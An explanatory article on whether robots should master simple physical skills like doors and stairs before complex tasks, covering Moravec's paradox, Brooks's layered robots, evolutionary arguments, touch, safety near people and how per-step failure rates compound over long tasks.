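# Simple physical skills before complex ones in robot learning

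## What it means to learn simple physical skills first

Robot learning is the branch of robotics in which engineers give a robot data or practice instead of step-by-step instructions, and a program works out how the robot should move. Many people in the field argue that a robot should reliably perform ordinary physical tasks, such as opening a door or climbing a flight of stairs, before anyone trains it for harder work or trusts it to do that work.

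Much of the view's appeal comes from the contrast between the acrobatics robots perform on stage and their trouble with ordinary stairs and doors. At the Spring Festival Gala in Beijing in February 2026, humanoid robots from the Chinese company Unitree performed spins, jumps and backflips alongside human performers (Understanding AI, 2026). In *Extreme-RGMT* (2026), a single learned controller took a Unitree humanoid with 29 degrees of freedom (roughly, controllable joints) through a standing backflip, an aerial cartwheel and a kip-up, which is a spring from the back to the feet. Yet for Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026), a reporter asked two senior engineers whether Atlas and Digit, two of the most credible humanoids, could handle any staircase or doorway. "Not reliably," said Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics, which makes Digit. Scott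 Kuindersma, who had recently left Boston Dynamics, the maker of Atlas, did not think the problem was totally solved. These robots can probably handle a particular door, but handling every door is harder. In *Video2DoorTraversal* (2026), a robot that had learned on a simulated copy of one door got through three similar but unfamiliar doors in 85 of 105 attempts.

The usual explanation is that a backflip mostly requires a robot to control its own body in free space, a physics problem that computers have handled well for decades, while climbing stairs or handling a drinking glass requires it to keep correcting its movements by sight as its surroundings change. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Robots are really advancing because they're learning to think for themselves*, reports this explanation from a conversation between a robotics chief executive and an investor, both of whom are selling a solution.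 But Fung (2026), a robotics lecturer at Cardiff Metropolitan University, gives a similar explanation in *Humanoid robots can sprint and box*. A robot has run 100 metres on a predictable track in 8.64 seconds, faster than the human world record. No robot can yet reliably do laundry from start to finish, where picking up one corner of a shirt moves the rest of it. Roboticists use the term Moravec's paradox for the general pattern that tasks easy for people are hard for machines.

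The contrast shows that learning an impressive skill does not give a robot the simple ones, which is a good reason to distrust backflips as a measure of progress. However, it also shows that a robot can learn the impressive skill without learning the simple ones at all.

### Three claims in one slogan

People who say that robots should learn simple skills first may mean any of three things:

1. **Necessity.** A robot cannot become good at complex physical tasks without experience of basic ones.
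2. **Order.** That experience must come before training on harder tasks, not alongside it.
3. **Mastery.** The robot must reach a set success rate on the basic tasks, a *mastery threshold*, before its training moves on.

Each claim depends on the one above it, so refuting necessity would also refute the other two. But evidence for one claim does not support the claims below it. Suppose every good household robot turns out to need practice with doors. Its engineers could still mix doors and dishwashing in the same training run from the first day, which would satisfy necessity but violate order. Or they could train the robot on doors until it succeeds six times in ten, then move on to dishes. That would follow the order without meeting a demanding threshold.

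*Fostering Robots* (2025) gives a clear example of the mastery claim. It proposes a *curriculum*, a planned sequence of training tasks or conditions, for home robots. In the Play phase, the robot moves around a single room with soft obstacles. In the Family phase, it patrols several rooms, uses lifts and copes with changing light. In the School phase, it does small household projects with tools. The robot must pass a safety gate before it moves to the next phase. This is a proposal, not an experiment, so it illustrates the claim but is not evidence for it.

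All three claims also have a milder version, with "helps" in place of "must". An order of learning that halves the training a robot needs would be worth having even if the robot would eventually have learned the same skills without it. A separate rule concerns trust and doesn't depend on any theory of learning. An owner might sensibly refuse to let a robot carry hot soup through the house until it can manage the doors, whatever order it learned things in.

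### What "simple" means

A simple task may be one that people find easy, one that is short, or one that a robot learns easily. A backflip is simple in the last two senses, but very few people can do one. In *Dynamic Policy Learning for Legged Robot with Simplified Model Pretraining* (2025), a four-legged robot trained in simulation and then completed the flip on real hardware in nine of ten consecutive attempts. A short task can still be hard for a robot. The robot in *Video2DoorTraversal* needs only about 13 seconds to approach a door, open it and go through, yet doors are the task the engineers would not vouch for.

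Even people who build robots misjudge which tasks are harder. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson, in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, set 15 household challenges and graded them bronze, silver and gold. The company Physical Intelligence then attempted them, and in *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) its researchers judged the silver-medal peanut butter sandwich harder than the gold-medal key, because the robot has to scoop and spread with a delicate touch. They also completed the gold-medal door challenge, which used a self-closing door. When Holson set a second, harder round in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, nobody had yet claimed the silver medal for doors, though perhaps only because nobody had entered.

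*Explore, Execute, Evolve* (2026) reports a similar reversal. OpenAI's general-purpose model Astra controlled a real robot on tasks labelled easy or hard. It folded a towel, a "hard" task, in all ten trials, and opened a drawer, an "easy" one, in eight out of ten. With so few trials, that gap could be luck, but the differences between tasks in a simulated benchmark from November 2026 are much too large to be luck. Laurente-Ticong, in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, reports that all nine language models tested earned full marks for steering a humanoid through a warehouse and the best could play a toy piano, but none put any laundry into the washing machine.

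The meaning of "simple" changes what "simple first" claims. If "simple" means whatever a robot learns easily, the claim is nearly true by definition, because the robot will succeed at those tasks first under almost any schedule. The claim is more substantial if "simple" means easy for people, but then a sceptic can fairly ask why a human sense of difficulty should determine the order in which a robot learns.

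### How robots learn today

A robot learns a *policy*, a rule that turns what it senses into movements. Engineers used to write these rules by hand with simplified physics, such as by treating a leg as an upside-down pendulum. Now they mostly train neural networks, in two main ways.

*Reinforcement learning* is trial and error, guided by a reward signal that scores each attempt. It takes an enormous number of attempts, so most of the practice happens in simulation, where a fall does no damage. Because a simulator never matches the world exactly, engineers vary the simulated weights, friction, motor strength and sensor noise from one attempt to the next so that the policy does not come to depend on one version of reality. This technique is called domain randomization. In the university lecture notes *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, Lee (2026) warns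 that too much variation can produce a cautious policy that moves less precisely even in normal conditions.

A skill can be reliable without being robust. *Reliability* is how often a robot succeeds when it repeats a task under ordinary conditions, and *robustness* is how well that success holds up when objects, places or forces differ from those in training. In *Continue, Abort, or Fall* (2026), a policy for a simulated front flip succeeded every time when conditions varied as much as they had in training, but only 86% of the time at twice that variation and 15% at four times.

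*Imitation learning* replaces trial and error with examples. In the standard recipe Holson describes, a person steers the robot through a 10-to-30-second activity hundreds of times, and a network learns to reproduce the recorded movements. He thinks laundry folding suits this method unusually well because it needs no sense of touch and little force, a simple pinching grip will do, and an error of a centimetre or two does no harm. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, Holson says that a different table, different lighting or a different sock might be enough to make the resulting skill fail, and that each step toward generality seems to take about ten times as much data.

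The main response to that fragility is to *pretrain* a network on varied data, then *fine-tune* it with shorter training on one task. The network is often a *vision-language-action model*, which takes in images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. For Holson's challenges, Physical Intelligence fine-tuned such a model with under nine hours of new data for most tasks. It succeeded in 52% of attempts on average and got 72% of the way through the typical task. The researchers also fine-tuned an ordinary vision-language model that had no earlier training on robot data. It completed none of the tasks and averaged 9% progress.

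That comparison is good evidence that some sort of physical experience helps a great deal. It doesn't show that learning the basics first is necessary, because the pretraining drew on a wide mixture of robot behaviour and not on a set of basics. According to Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming*, OpenAI did not design Astra to deal with the physical world, yet the model can teach itself to paint the Golden Gate Bridge with a robot arm. Astra is slow, taking about 24 minutes to fold each towel in *Explore, Execute, Evolve*. But anyone who holds the strict view that a machine must first practise the basics in a body has to explain how Astra can fold towels at all.

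Training order is most visible in reinforcement learning. If a task is so hard that the robot never succeeds, the robot gets no useful reward signal to learn from. A curriculum avoids this by starting with cases the robot can sometimes manage. Lee gives the example of a legged robot that begins on level ground at modest speeds and later meets rough terrain and pushes. Engineers can fix the schedule in advance or use a mastery threshold, where the robot's success rate determines when it advances. Lee also advises them to keep training on some of the earlier cases because of *forgetting*, the loss of an earlier skill while a later one is trained. Pretraining followed by fine-tuning is also ordered, but from general to particular rather than from easy to hard, so its success is not an argument for starting with simple skills such as opening doors.

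### Two things that "compound"

Advocates of basic skills often say that such skills compound, and sometimes they mean that failures build up within one long task. A *long-horizon task*, such as tidying a room, consists of many dependent steps, and small failures in those steps add up as *compounding errors*. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) records a run on 3 July 2024 in which a humanoid called Nadia attempted three laboratory doors. It had cleared the first door after 16 seconds and the second after 53. It opened the third but fell on the way through, so the run failed.

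At other times they mean *transfer*, the effect, good or bad, of learning one task on learning or performing another. A robot that has practised on many door handles may learn to open cupboards and turn taps more quickly. *Explore, Execute, Evolve* gives a small example of transfer between models. Astra built up skills by exploring a set of tasks. When another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was given those skills, it succeeded on all six tasks in the test, including three on which it had never succeeded before. All six tasks were easy, however, so the result does not show transfer from easy tasks to hard ones. Exploration also did not help on every task. Astra's own score at removing a string from a needle fell from seven out of ten to five.

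In *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain (2026) reviewed robot performance across industrial, household and navigation tasks and found very little of the more ambitious kind of transfer. They reported that no robot had learned new recipes from a handful of demonstrations by building on cooking skills it already had. They advise against assuming transfer unless someone has explicitly shown it.

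Because failures accumulate over a long task, each part of it should be dependable, however the robot learned it. The case for learning simple skills first depends on transfer, meaning that robustness gained on simple tasks carries over to complex ones. A robot can be dependable at one task without being evidence of transfer. Popular Science's *Robots are finally folding towels* reports the French company Gobano Robotics' claim that its purpose-built robot worked an 18-hour shift in an industrial laundry with a 99.5% success rate, at 68% of a human worker's pace. That would make it an excellent part of a chain of laundry machines, but whether folding would help it learn to iron is unknown.

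Some people in the industry expect that chaining simple skills together will be enough. Alex Gajewski, a co-founder of the robotics laboratory Pantograph, argues in Hindustan Times that once a robot can reliably perform a series of dexterous acts, existing AI can already combine them into complex tasks. He may be right about tasks that consist of separate acts. His argument applies less well to Fung's example of the sleeve that slips out of the robot's hand halfway through a fold, because the robot has to notice the slip and improvise.

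### What each kind of evidence can show

Researchers can calculate what a given success rate per step implies for a whole task, but they need to get the rates from elsewhere, and the simplest formulas assume that one failure does not make the next more likely. Infants do become competent, and studies of them can show how much of what a baby learns while crawling carries over to walking. But babies grow while they learn, and researchers cannot randomly assign their developmental histories, so it is difficult to separate the effect of order from the effect of age.

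When researchers successfully train a robot in infant-like stages, they show that stages can work. To show that the stages mattered, they need to compare it with a robot that gets the same amount of practice without them. Controlled training experiments make this comparison, and they are the only direct test of the claims about order and mastery. If the experiments are run in simulation, the results may not hold for physical robots. Measurements of chained skills provide evidence about how errors compound, but not about how a robot should learn the skills.

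Demonstration videos deserve the least weight. Newman (2026), in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, points out that a video may show the one success in a hundred attempts, in a scene the company arranged to avoid trouble. Holson's rules require an uncut video. In the first round, the video also had to run at normal speed, but Holson dropped that condition for the second. Banning cuts prevents splicing, but a robot can still win with a single success.

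Trials in homes and workplaces come closest to measuring what buyers care about, because they test reliability and robustness together. But they are a poor way to find out why a robot succeeds, because competing robots differ in hardware, data and training all at once. They could still disprove the strict mastery claim if even one robot did complex work well without first mastering the simple tasks.

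## Arguments from evolution and from engineering

The main arguments for starting with simple physical skills date from the 1980s, when engineers wrote a robot's behaviour by hand. Most researchers in artificial intelligence then worked on reasoning, planning and games such as chess, and a few roboticists thought this was the wrong place to start. They were arguing about how to build any kind of intelligent machine, which is a much broader question than the order in which a robot should learn physical skills.

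### Building in layers

Rodney Brooks, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set out the engineering argument in *Intelligence Without Representation*, which he wrote in 1987 and published in 1991. The usual plan was to divide human-level intelligence into parts such as vision, language and planning, build each part separately and join them later. Brooks thought this would fail because nobody knew what information the parts should pass to one another. Planning researchers, for example, tended to assume that a vision system would give them a list of named objects and their positions. As Brooks pointed out in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), such a list is enough to work out how a monkey can reach some bananas, but not to decide whether the bananas are rotten.

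His alternative comes to this:

1. Nobody can specify in advance the right connections between the parts of an intelligent system.
2. If a complete system has to sense and act in the real world, bad connections show up as failures.
3. So engineers should build a simple but complete creature, test it in the real world, and only then add another ability, so that they have a working creature at every stage.

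Brooks called his design for such creatures the subsumption architecture. Each layer of the control program connects sensors to motors, and the lowest can run the robot by itself. A higher layer can inhibit a lower one, blocking its message, or suppress it, replacing the message with a new one. Either effect lasts only two ticks of the program's clock, about 0.08 seconds on most of the robots, so a higher layer has to keep sending messages to keep control. If it stops, the lower layer's simpler behaviour resumes.

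His first robot of this kind, Allen, had three layers. The lowest treated every sonar echo as a force pushing the robot away, stronger for nearer objects, and moved the robot in the direction of the total push. A separate reflex stopped it if something was directly ahead. The second layer made Allen wander by picking a random heading every ten seconds or so and combining it with the push from obstacles. The third looked for distant places and steered towards them. Because avoiding obstacles still changed Allen's path, this layer had to measure how far the robot had actually travelled and correct the heading. Two toy cars called Tom and Jerry used a similar scheme to chase moving objects, while the lowest layer kept them from hitting those objects. Their whole program fitted on a chip with 256 logic gates.

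Here robustness on a simple task carried over to a harder one. The chasing cars avoided collisions because the collision layer was still running underneath. But Brooks and his colleagues had arranged this by hand, and the layers did not learn. If engineers train a single neural network on doors and then on dishes, no separate layer keeps the network from forgetting the door skill. The success of the layered robots is therefore good evidence for building simple layers first, but rather weak evidence for training a network on simple tasks first.

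Brooks also rejected the version of "simple first" that starts by simplifying the robot's surroundings. He wanted to make the robot simple and keep the world at full difficulty. In *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks (1991) looked back at three early mobile robots, Shakey, the Stanford Cart and Hilare, which worked in specially prepared spaces where almost nothing moved. In some of Shakey's experiments a "gremlin" secretly shifted a block, usually once in a run of many hours, and the Cart lost track of its position because the shadows moved with the sun. The builders seem to have assumed that they could solve the motionless case first and the moving one afterwards. According to Brooks, nobody ever extended any of these systems that way.

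Modern curricula often do what he warned against, yet legged robots that start on level ground go on to handle rough terrain. The failure of the early machines therefore does not apply to all robots, but it does show that an easy version of a task can leave out what makes the task hard.

### The argument from evolution

In *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World* (1980), Hans Moravec, who worked on the Stanford Cart, gave a biological reason for starting with movement. He observed that plants and animals fixed to one spot have neither image-forming eyes nor complex nervous systems, while good eyesight and comparative intelligence arose separately in mammals, in birds, and in octopuses and squid. His best example is the octopus, because most of its mollusc relatives are slow, nearly blind shellfish. He describes an octopus that failed to reach a lobster in a corked fishbowl, then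 gripped the bowl with some arms and the cork with another, and pulled. His explanation was that a moving animal meets so many different situations that general methods work better than specialised ones. He concluded only that mobility might be one route to intelligent machines.

Brooks went further, inferring from the timing of evolution that language, reason and expert knowledge "are all rather simple once the essence of being and reacting are available". In his 1990 chronology, single cells appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, fish and other vertebrates about 550 million years ago, and humans in roughly their present form 2.5 million years ago. Writing is less than 5,000 years old. Moving, sensing and staying alive therefore took nearly all of that time to evolve.

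This inference depends on the premise that a step that was slow in evolution is hard for an engineer, which there is little reason to believe. In the same chronology, a billion years separate the first cells from the first photosynthetic plants, but that gap is little evidence of how hard it is to make a solar panel. Evolution could also proceed only through intermediate animals that survived, a constraint engineers don't have. Brooks himself warned in 1991 that evolution patches new designs together from old ones, and that its solutions for intelligence might be far from the best.

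Brooks also considered the possibility that evolution may have sped up because symbols had emerged, in which case researchers could skip the slow early stage and work with symbols directly. He replied that mobile robots built around symbols performed worse than his own. That was fair for mobile robots in 1990, but it could not settle the question for machines that do not move.

The best-known form of the argument is Moravec's explanation of the paradox named after him. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, as quoted in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, he wrote that computers could play checkers well but lacked the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He believed abstract thought seems difficult only because humans have had less than 100,000 years to get good at it, whereas perception and movement evolved over about a billion years.

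Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, put this in terms of hardware. A person doing arithmetic uses billions of neurons to process about one digit a second, which is why even early computers looked superhuman at it. Computers compare poorly with people at vision. The retina detects edges and movement about 10 million times a second, and a computer needs a few hundred instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes more than a billion instructions a second. Moravec scaled this figure up by the brain's weight, which he admitted was risky, and estimated that matching the whole human brain would take about 100,000 times as many instructions a second.

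He expected robots to retrace evolution as computers became faster. He thought that by 2010, robots with lizard-like minds, running at 5,000 million instructions a second, might do almost any simple chore, and that mouse-like and then monkey-like generations would follow. Ordinary computers passed that speed before 2010, but general-purpose household robots did not arrive with them, so a shortage of computing power cannot have been the only obstacle.

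In *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (2022), Zador, Escola and colleagues turned the evolutionary argument into a research programme. They propose an embodied Turing test, which an artificial animal passes if nobody can tell its behaviour from the real animal's. An artificial beaver, for example, would have to build a dam. Researchers would start with worms and progress through flies, fish, rodents and primates, judging each artificial animal against recordings of real ones. They could do much of this work in simulation. Zador and colleagues quote Moravec on how long sensorimotor skills have been evolving, and conclude that matching animals would be most of the work and the remaining step to human-level intelligence would be "considerably smaller".

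One difficulty is that behaviour depends on the body as well as the brain. The Transmitter's *Breaking the jar*, which supports the programme, describes a dead trout that undulates in a current and surges upstream towards a rock. The movement comes entirely from the water and the shape and flexibility of the trout's body. If a controller passed a fish test, part of its success might therefore come from the fish's body, and that part would not help it control a squirrel's body.

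### Has anyone tested the paradox?

Testing Moravec's paradox would require taking a fair sample of tasks, rating how hard each one is for people and for machines, and checking whether the ratings are opposed. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* argues that nobody has done this, and that the pattern looks convincing because researchers only discuss half of the cases. Tic-tac-toe is easy for both people and computers, so it doesn't interest researchers. Predicting share prices is hard for both, so serious researchers mostly avoid it. The remaining tasks fit the paradox because they are either easier for people, such as football, or easier for machines, such as searching the web.

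The essay also has a good counterexample to the evolutionary explanation. Sight is one of the oldest and most elaborate abilities animals have, and people used to cite computer vision as a standard example of the paradox. Then, around 2012, deep learning greatly improved machines' ability to recognise objects, using ideas mostly older than Moravec's book. The backflip also fits the explanation poorly, because bodily movements are supposed to be hard for machines.

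The essay's view of reasoning has held up less well. It treats AI that could replace human experts in scientific research as a distant prospect. But it also suggests that progress may depend on whether a machine can get fast and accurate feedback on its attempts, and this seems a better predictor than evolutionary age. A program can check a chess move or a line of a formal proof almost immediately, while checking whether a robot has folded a shirt acceptably takes a camera and a judgement, and somebody has to crumple the shirt again before the next attempt.

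The paradox therefore describes some striking cases, but it should not be used to predict which skill machines will acquire next or to decide which one a robot should learn first. This does not make household robots any easier to build.

### Mathematics without a body

In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that settles the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The problem is whether the standard equations of fluid flow can break down. The proof shows that a fluid starting at rest and pushed by a smooth outside force can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*, OpenAI ran roughly 10,000 AI agents for about 88 hours and then checked every step with a program called Lean. Mathematicians still disagree about who deserves credit for the approach, but nobody in that dispute suggests that the agents needed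 bodies. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes agents that could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send one another messages.

This is very hard to reconcile with the idea that a machine must master movement before it can reason well. *Intelligence without Robots* made a version of this objection much earlier, in reply to Brooks. It argued that robots are neither necessary nor sufficient as a basis for AI research, and that researchers could study complete agents with less cost and effort in real software environments such as operating systems and databases. The agents that solved Navier–Stokes worked in similar environments.

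OpenAI also gave its agents some simpler questions. Nearly 100 agents settled one of these, about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved more agents to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. Nobody tested how agents would have done without that solution, so its contribution is uncertain. But the two problems are closely related, so if the Euler solution did help, that is a reason to choose easy tasks that resemble the hard one.

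A defender of Brooks could reply that the model learned from text written by people with bodies, and so drew on their physical experience. That may be true, but anyone who makes this reply gives up the practical claim, because a developer can then get the benefit of physical experience from text without building a robot. Brooks concedes much of this in his 2025 essay *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, where he says that language models became fluent without the grounding in real-world experience that everyone had expected them to need, and that the change made his head spin.

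Nobody has built the artificial rat that Zador and colleagues describe, so nobody knows how small the step from there to human-level intelligence would be. Their forecast could still be right, but it describes one possible route to human-level intelligence, and OpenAI reached a famous theorem by a different route.

Yann LeCun, one of Zador's co-authors and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, still holds the stronger position. *Yann LeCun Raises $1 Billion To Build AI* (Slashdot) reports his argument that most human reasoning is grounded in the physical world, not in language. In July 2026, he said that machines could not yet do what a 10-year-old can, "or even what a cat can do" (*LeCun at RAISE*, French Tech Journal). When Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, took the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November as a sign that superintelligence was arriving, LeCun replied that an AI that still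 cannot drive is a funny sort of superintelligence (Imperatrice, 2026, *La superintelligence est en train d'arriver*).

LeCun's cat example is stronger than his driving example, since driverless cars already carry passengers on public roads, even if none can drive everywhere. IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI* quotes his point that any house cat can plan very complex actions. No robot moves around an unfamiliar house as well as a cat does. But this doesn't contradict the proof, because Wang and LeCun could agree on everything that current systems can and cannot do and still disagree about whether to call them superintelligent.

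LeCun's positive argument is based on how much data children get from vision. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* gives his estimate that all the text on the internet comes to about 10<sup>14</sup> bytes, which would take a person 400,000 years to read, and that a four-year-old has taken in about as much through vision alone. Much of that visual data is repetitive, so the child has not necessarily learned as much as the text contains, but LeCun thinks the data is rich in information about how objects behave. His company, AMI, trains models on video to predict a simplified description of what comes next, leaving out unpredictable details such as the path of every droplet when a bottle smashes.

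In LeCun's example, which people sometimes cite in support of teaching simple skills first, a child learns about gravity mostly by watching. If he is right, a robot needs a great deal of physical experience, but much of it could be second-hand. That would support a mild form of the necessity claim, but it gives no reason to make a robot practise doors before dishes or to set a pass mark.

### Why hands may be different

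The mathematical results do not affect the narrower claim that a robot may still need physical experience to become good at physical tasks. In a 2025 essay, Brooks defends a stronger version of that claim, that the experience must include touch.

Brooks starts from the successes of machine learning in speech, images and text. In each case, he says, engineers first put the raw signal into a form that suited the problem. Speech systems split sound into frequency bands, using methods from telephone engineering that preserve what a human listener needs. Image systems keep neighbouring points together and look for the same pattern everywhere in the picture, an idea inspired by studies of the visual systems of cats and monkeys. Engineers have no comparable tradition of recording, storing and replaying touch. Companies such as Figure and Tesla nevertheless planned to teach humanoids manual skills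 mainly from video of people at work. Brooks expects this to fail because the video leaves out most of what the hand senses.

He puts the number of touch receptors in the hairless skin of a human hand at about 17,000, and describes an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. A woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she fumbled, dropped matches and took about four times as long.

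The experiment shows how much people rely on touch, but the participant had learned the task with working fingertips, and she still lit the match. A system that never had touch might learn to use other signals. One reader of the essay made this objection, and Brooks answered that he was ruling out ordinary cameras alone, not every substitute. Another reader mentioned a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and works as a law clerk. Brooks replied that her dexterity is very different from other people's, and that she could not do tasks that factory or nursing work demands, such as picking the right object out of a bag she cannot see into.

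Since then, Physical Intelligence's robots have succeeded in about half of their attempts at the household challenges that Brooks used to show how far off dexterity was. That is still far from what he means by human dexterity, but his flat prediction that today's humanoids won't learn it looks too confident. His argument is about what the training data should contain. A company could accept it, fit its robots with excellent artificial skin, and still train them on easy and hard tasks together from the start.

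### Working near people

The case for making basic skills dependable is strongest when a robot shares a room with people. A robot that carries a tray, makes a bed or helps someone stand also has to walk, stop and keep its balance. If it fails at any of these, it can hurt someone, however well it does the rest of the job. So it should be dependable at these basic skills before it works near people.

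Brooks explains that today's walking humanoids are stiff and keep their balance by using powerful motors to put energy into the legs very quickly. If the robot falls anyway, its legs can swing freely with that energy and strike whatever is nearby. The danger grows sharply with size, because a robot twice as tall with the same proportions has eight times the mass, and Brooks estimates that it needs at least eight times the energy to balance. The apparent safety of small humanoids is therefore poor evidence that full-size ones are safe. He advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-size robot while it walks, and does not expect regulators to certify such robots for use around people until someone designs a safer kind.

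Customers can demand high reliability even from simple machines. Moravec wrote in 2000 that buyers of industrial mobile robots routinely rejected ones that worked perfectly for a month and then got stuck in a corner, ran over an employee's foot or fell down the stairs. Buyers would forgive a mistake after six months without one. Some robots ran for years without faults because their makers had fixed the failures in order, starting with the most common. But these robots followed routes planned in advance, and their reliability did not extend to new surroundings. The standard is even harder to meet in long jobs, because errors compound.

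Factories can also keep people safe by keeping them away from the robots. A commenter on Brooks's essay who appears to work on the humanoid Digit pointed out that industry already accepts robots in areas separated from workers. A robot that is clumsy at basic actions can still be useful in a closed cell, but not for helping an elderly person out of bed.

The safety argument is a reason to require safe basic movements before a robot starts work, but not to train them first. A robot can learn to walk and to load a dishwasher in the same simulation, where its falls hurt nobody, and then take a strict walking test before it enters a kitchen. The exception is a robot that learns by trial and error among people, which needs safe basic movements before it starts. In 1948, Alan Turing suggested that a machine might need to roam the countryside to learn for itself, and added that the danger to ordinary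 citizens would be serious. Even a robot that passes the walking test early needs to pass it again after its last round of training, because later training can damage the skill.

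## How failure rates multiply, in use and in training

The robot in *Video2DoorTraversal* got through unfamiliar doors in 81% of its attempts. If it had to pass five such doors to deliver a parcel, and the result at one door didn't affect its chances at the next, it would arrive about 35% of the time. This is the main mathematical argument for making basic skills reliable. The main mathematical argument for training in stages is a similar calculation of how long a robot takes to discover how to do a task with many steps.

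### The product rule

If a task has n steps and the robot succeeds at each one independently with probability p, it completes the whole task with probability p<sup>n</sup>.

| Success per step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% | 8% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% | 61% |
| 99.5% | 98% | 95% | 90% | 78% |

A robot that succeeds at 95% of its steps finishes a 20-step job only about a third of the time. To finish nine jobs in ten, it needs to succeed at about 99.5% of its steps. When failures are rare, the failure rate for the whole job is roughly the failure rate per step multiplied by the number of steps. For example, a job with 20 steps that each fail 0.5% of the time fails about 10% of the time.

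If the steps have different success rates, the success rate of the whole plan is the product of those rates. Averaging them can be misleading. The Stanford dissertation *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) compares a plan of ten skills that each work 90% of the time with a plan of nine skills that always work and one that never does. The average is 90% in both cases, but the first plan succeeds 35% of the time and the second never succeeds.

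### Skills that recur

If a task uses a skill m times and each use succeeds with probability p, the skill contributes a factor of p<sup>m</sup> to the task's success rate. A 20-step job might consist of ten grasps and ten other skills used once each, all with a 95% success rate. Raising grasping to 99% lifts the success rate of the whole job from 36% to 54%. The same improvement in one of the other skills lifts it only to 37%, and perfecting that skill would lift it to 38%. This is the strongest formal reason to perfect recurring skills, and grasping, walking and opening doors recur in many household jobs.

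However, the formula includes only how often the task needs each skill and how often that skill fails, not how simple the skill is or when it is trained. A robot that grasps ten times per job, with a 99% success rate for each grasp, fails about 10% of its jobs because of grasping. If each job also requires it to unscrew one jar, and it manages that 60% of the time, its engineers should work on unscrewing, which causes 40% of attempts to fail.

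### Noticing a failure and trying again

The product rule treats any failed step as the end of the job, but a person who misses a door handle just reaches for it again. Suppose a robot notices a failed step with probability r and then retries it once. Its chance of getting through the step becomes

p + (1 − p)rp

The first term is the chance that the first attempt succeeds. The rest is the chance that it fails but the robot notices and corrects the failure. With p = 0.95 and r = 0.8, the step succeeds 98.8% of the time. Twenty such steps in a row succeed about 79% of the time, compared with 36% without recovery, so recovery can substitute for near-perfect first attempts.

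In this example, detecting failures matters more than allowing extra retries. If the robot could retry without limit but still missed a fifth of its failures, it would finish 81% of its jobs, hardly better than with a single retry. If it detected every failure and retried once, it would finish 95%. An engineer with a fairly good door-opening policy might therefore gain more by teaching the robot to check whether the latch has moved than by training it further on turning the handle.

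The formula assumes that the second attempt is as likely to work as the first. That is reasonable if the robot's fingers slipped, but not if the handle is stiff and the robot pulls it the same way again. If second attempts work only half the time, the figure for twenty steps falls from 79% to 54%.

It also assumes that a failure leaves the earlier work intact. The economist Herbert Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, showed why this matters with two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. A phone call interrupts each man about once every hundred parts he adds. Tempus's unfinished watch falls apart whenever he puts it down, so he completes 44 watches in every million he starts. Hora builds stable groups of ten parts, then joins the groups, and he completes nine groups in ten without interruption. Simon estimated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times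 as long per watch as Hora. Counting every part each man fits gives a figure nearer 2,000.

Household jobs vary in the same way. When a robot drops a towel, the ones it has already folded stay folded. But retrying doesn't help after it drops a tray of glasses, so carrying the tray needs a very high first-time success rate.

### Why a robot must know that it failed

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Remember What Changes the Odds*, prove that some robots cannot benefit from retrying. In their example, a robot returns to the same resting position after each attempt to press a button. Its camera may show the same scene before the first attempt, after a failed one and after a successful one, so a policy that uses only the current image cannot distinguish these cases.

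In their proof, a task has N steps, and each step has two possible methods, only one of which works. Before its first attempt the robot knows only that one method is more likely to be right, with probability ρ (for example, 70%). The argument then runs as follows:

1. The policy is deterministic, so it always responds to the same input with the same action.
2. A failed attempt leaves the input unchanged, so the robot uses the same wrong method on every retry.
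3. It can therefore complete a step only if its first choice was right, which has a probability of at most ρ.
4. The right methods for different steps are independent, so the chance of completing all N steps is at most ρ<sup>N</sup>.

At ρ = 0.7, the robot can complete at most about 12% of six-step tasks and 3% of ten-step tasks, however long it keeps trying. Liu and colleagues also simulated such a chain, with added hazards such as random slips. A policy with no record of its failures completed 8.9% of six-step tasks and 1.7% of ten-step tasks. With a memory that recorded failures as well as progress, it completed 91.6% and 88.0%.

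The chain was designed to expose this weakness, so gains of that size should not be expected on real robots. A robot without a memory can also get past the ceiling if it sometimes picks a method at random or has a sensor that shows the failure. But the proof does show that more practice cannot raise the success rate of first attempts above 70%, because nothing the robot can see beforehand shows which method is right. Training that required 95% success on first attempts before moving on would therefore never advance.

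### When steps depend on one another

Steps are rarely independent in practice, partly because some surroundings are harder than others. Suppose a robot never fails in half of all homes and succeeds at 90% of steps in the other half. Its average is 95% per step, so the product rule predicts that it will finish 36% of 20-step jobs. It will actually finish 56%, because its failures are concentrated in the difficult homes, where it will finish only 12%.

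Dependence between steps can also make failure more likely, because each step starts from wherever the last one ended. In Agia's main example, a robot has to use a hook to pull a block within reach. It can pick up the hook but hold it in a way that stops it from reaching the block. A test of picking up hooks would count this as a success, even though the whole task will fail.

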